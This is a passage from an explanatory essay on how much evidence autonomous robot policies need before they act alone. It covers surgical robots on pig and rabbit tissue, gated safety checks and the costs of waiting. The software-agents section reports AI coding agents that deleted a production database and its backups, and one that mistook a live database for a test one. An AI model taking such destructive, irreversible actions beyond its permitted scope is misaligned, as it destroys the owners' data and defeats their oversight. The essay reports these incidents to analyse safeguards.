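SRT-H, the robot that Kim and colleagues tested on pig gallbladders, made the cuts as well. It combines two cloned policies. Every three seconds, the higher-level policy uses the five latest endoscope images to choose the next step and decide whether to correct the current one. The lower-level policy turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the higher-level policy was 97% accurate in identifying the next step and 95% accurate in identifying the need for a correction. It chose the right correction from 18 types only 70% of the time.

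The robot finished all eight operations, though it corrected itself about six times in each, according to ZME Science. Its training data had prepared it well for this, with 5,155 recoveries as well as 13,188 ordinary demonstrations, which two research assistants recorded on tissue from 34 pigs (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the higher-level policy with a version of DAgger.

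There is much less evidence about the cuts. To use each piece of tissue many times, the demonstrators fitted clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, making the real cut only in the final repetition. For the other cutting demonstrations, the researchers edited the recorded scissor positions to add the closing movement. With two tubes in each of 34 gallbladders, the recordings contain at most about 68 real cuts, so they provide few examples of what happens after one.

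People had also made the task easier by clearing away tissue until both tubes were visible and by excluding about 10% of specimens from the dataset because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. Most bile duct injuries come from misread anatomy, so these steps removed much of the hardest part of the operation from the robot's task.

Counting the 16 cuts separately lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 31% per operation to 17% per cut, but only if the two cuts on each gallbladder are independent. Showing that the robot matches surgeons' 0.1% rate of major bile duct injuries would take about 3,000 operations without one. Dead tissue also doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and the team acknowledges that living tissue will bring new problems.

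Letting the robot act alone was still reasonable because a wrong cut would have spoiled only a specimen. Researchers can make the setting more dangerous or give the policy more authority, but they should avoid doing both at once.

### Four rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) moved a cloned policy to living animals and gave some of its decisions back to a surgeon. The task was to remove a rabbit's appendix with an instrument that cuts tissue using an electric current.

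The first step was to compare 31 policy designs in a simulator, with 16 runs each. To succeed, a policy had to lift the appendix, reach the cutting site and close its instrument on the tissue, without straining the point where an instrument enters the body. Avoiding strain was not enough, because a policy that does nothing also avoids it. In one series of designs, prediction error on held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142 while the share of unsafe runs rose from 6% to 69%. An entry test based on prediction error would therefore have promoted the least safe design in the series.

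The best design then ran on a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes over 15 sessions without an unsafe strain. For living rabbits, the researchers retrained the policy from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four live animals. The simulator and cadaver tests therefore supported the design but did not cover the retrained policy.

Yee and colleagues set error limits in advance that the new policy had to meet on held-out recordings. It could wrongly switch on the current in at most 5% of cases and fail to switch it on in at most 30%. Its rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. False activation rightly had the stricter limit, because a missed activation usually only delays the cut.

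The network that was supposed to recognise the current phase of the operation failed its cadaver test, typically jumping to the last phase within about 11 seconds. In the live animals, the surgeon therefore selected each phase with a keypress. It was sensible to take this function away from the network while the rest of the system advanced, and the network's phase later matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time.

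The current could flow only after five checks:

- the policy's request was strong enough
- it made the request twice in a row
- the cutting instrument was closed
- the system was armed
- the operator's safety switch allowed it

These five checks are not independent, because a policy that is confidently wrong passes both of the first two. A closed instrument may also be holding the wrong tissue, which the surgeon still had to recognise.

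The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, an automatic limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week. One failure in four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 75%. Yee and colleagues also report that the cutting instrument was closed in all 108 measurements taken while the policy was applying current. These measurements come from only three operations, at ten per second, so they aren't 108 independent trials.

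### Software agents

Software agents that send messages, make payments or delete files need the same distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable actions, and neither approval nor undo has been fully reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who keep approving a coding agent's actions eventually stop paying close attention. Users approve 93% of its requests, and the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones (Resilient Cyber). Many of those requests may deserve approval, but the figures suggest that approval is a weak safeguard when people are asked for it constantly. Blockchain News reports that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible, so asking only about those would mean one request per 125 actions. Undo failed at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, when an agent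 deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). In July, an agent confused a live database with a test one, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). A backup is a useful safeguard only if the agent has no permission to delete it and someone has practised restoring it.

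### What waiting costs

Every extra trial delays the policy's benefits and takes up an expert's time. If a driver has to watch all 150,000 dock trips, they will spend 833 hours looking for something that almost never happens. Waiting can also cause accidents, because the people doing the work in the meantime make mistakes too.

Suppose human drivers lose one robot in 10,000 trips, and the owner keeps them at the controls for another 150,000 trips while waiting for better evidence. They will lose about 15 robots. If the policy and its safeguards fail once in 50,000 trips, the policy would have lost three, so waiting loses 12 more robots. If the shared camera fault is present, the policy would have lost about 24, so waiting saves nine. The owner doesn't know whether the fault is present, and a few afternoons of staged tests in low sun are a much cheaper way to find out than either waiting or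 handing over to the policy.

The entry test should also use a relevant comparison, such as these drivers. Showing that the policy is at least as safe as they are takes 30,000 clean trips, a fifth of the number needed to show a rate of at most one fall in 50,000 trips. An owner who demands the higher standard should have a reason, such as the possibility that one software fault will affect all ten robots on the same day.

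Waiting could do much more harm in surgery. At 500,000 gallbladder operations a year, an injury rate of 0.1% means 500 serious injuries. A robot that halved the rate would prevent 250 injuries a year, while one with a rate of 1% would cause 4,500 more. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030, so some patients may have to wait longer for surgery without robots. But SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, and people still had to load its clips and change its instruments, so it wouldn't yet save anyone much time.

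A trial of 3,000 supervised operations would be 0.6% of a year's total. If a hundred hospitals shared the trial equally, each would do 30 operations, with a surgeon approving every cut. The delay would be modest if the policy stayed the same throughout. If engineers retrained it halfway through, the first 1,500 operations would be evidence about a policy no longer in use. Engineers should therefore save their improvements for the next version and test that version from the beginning.
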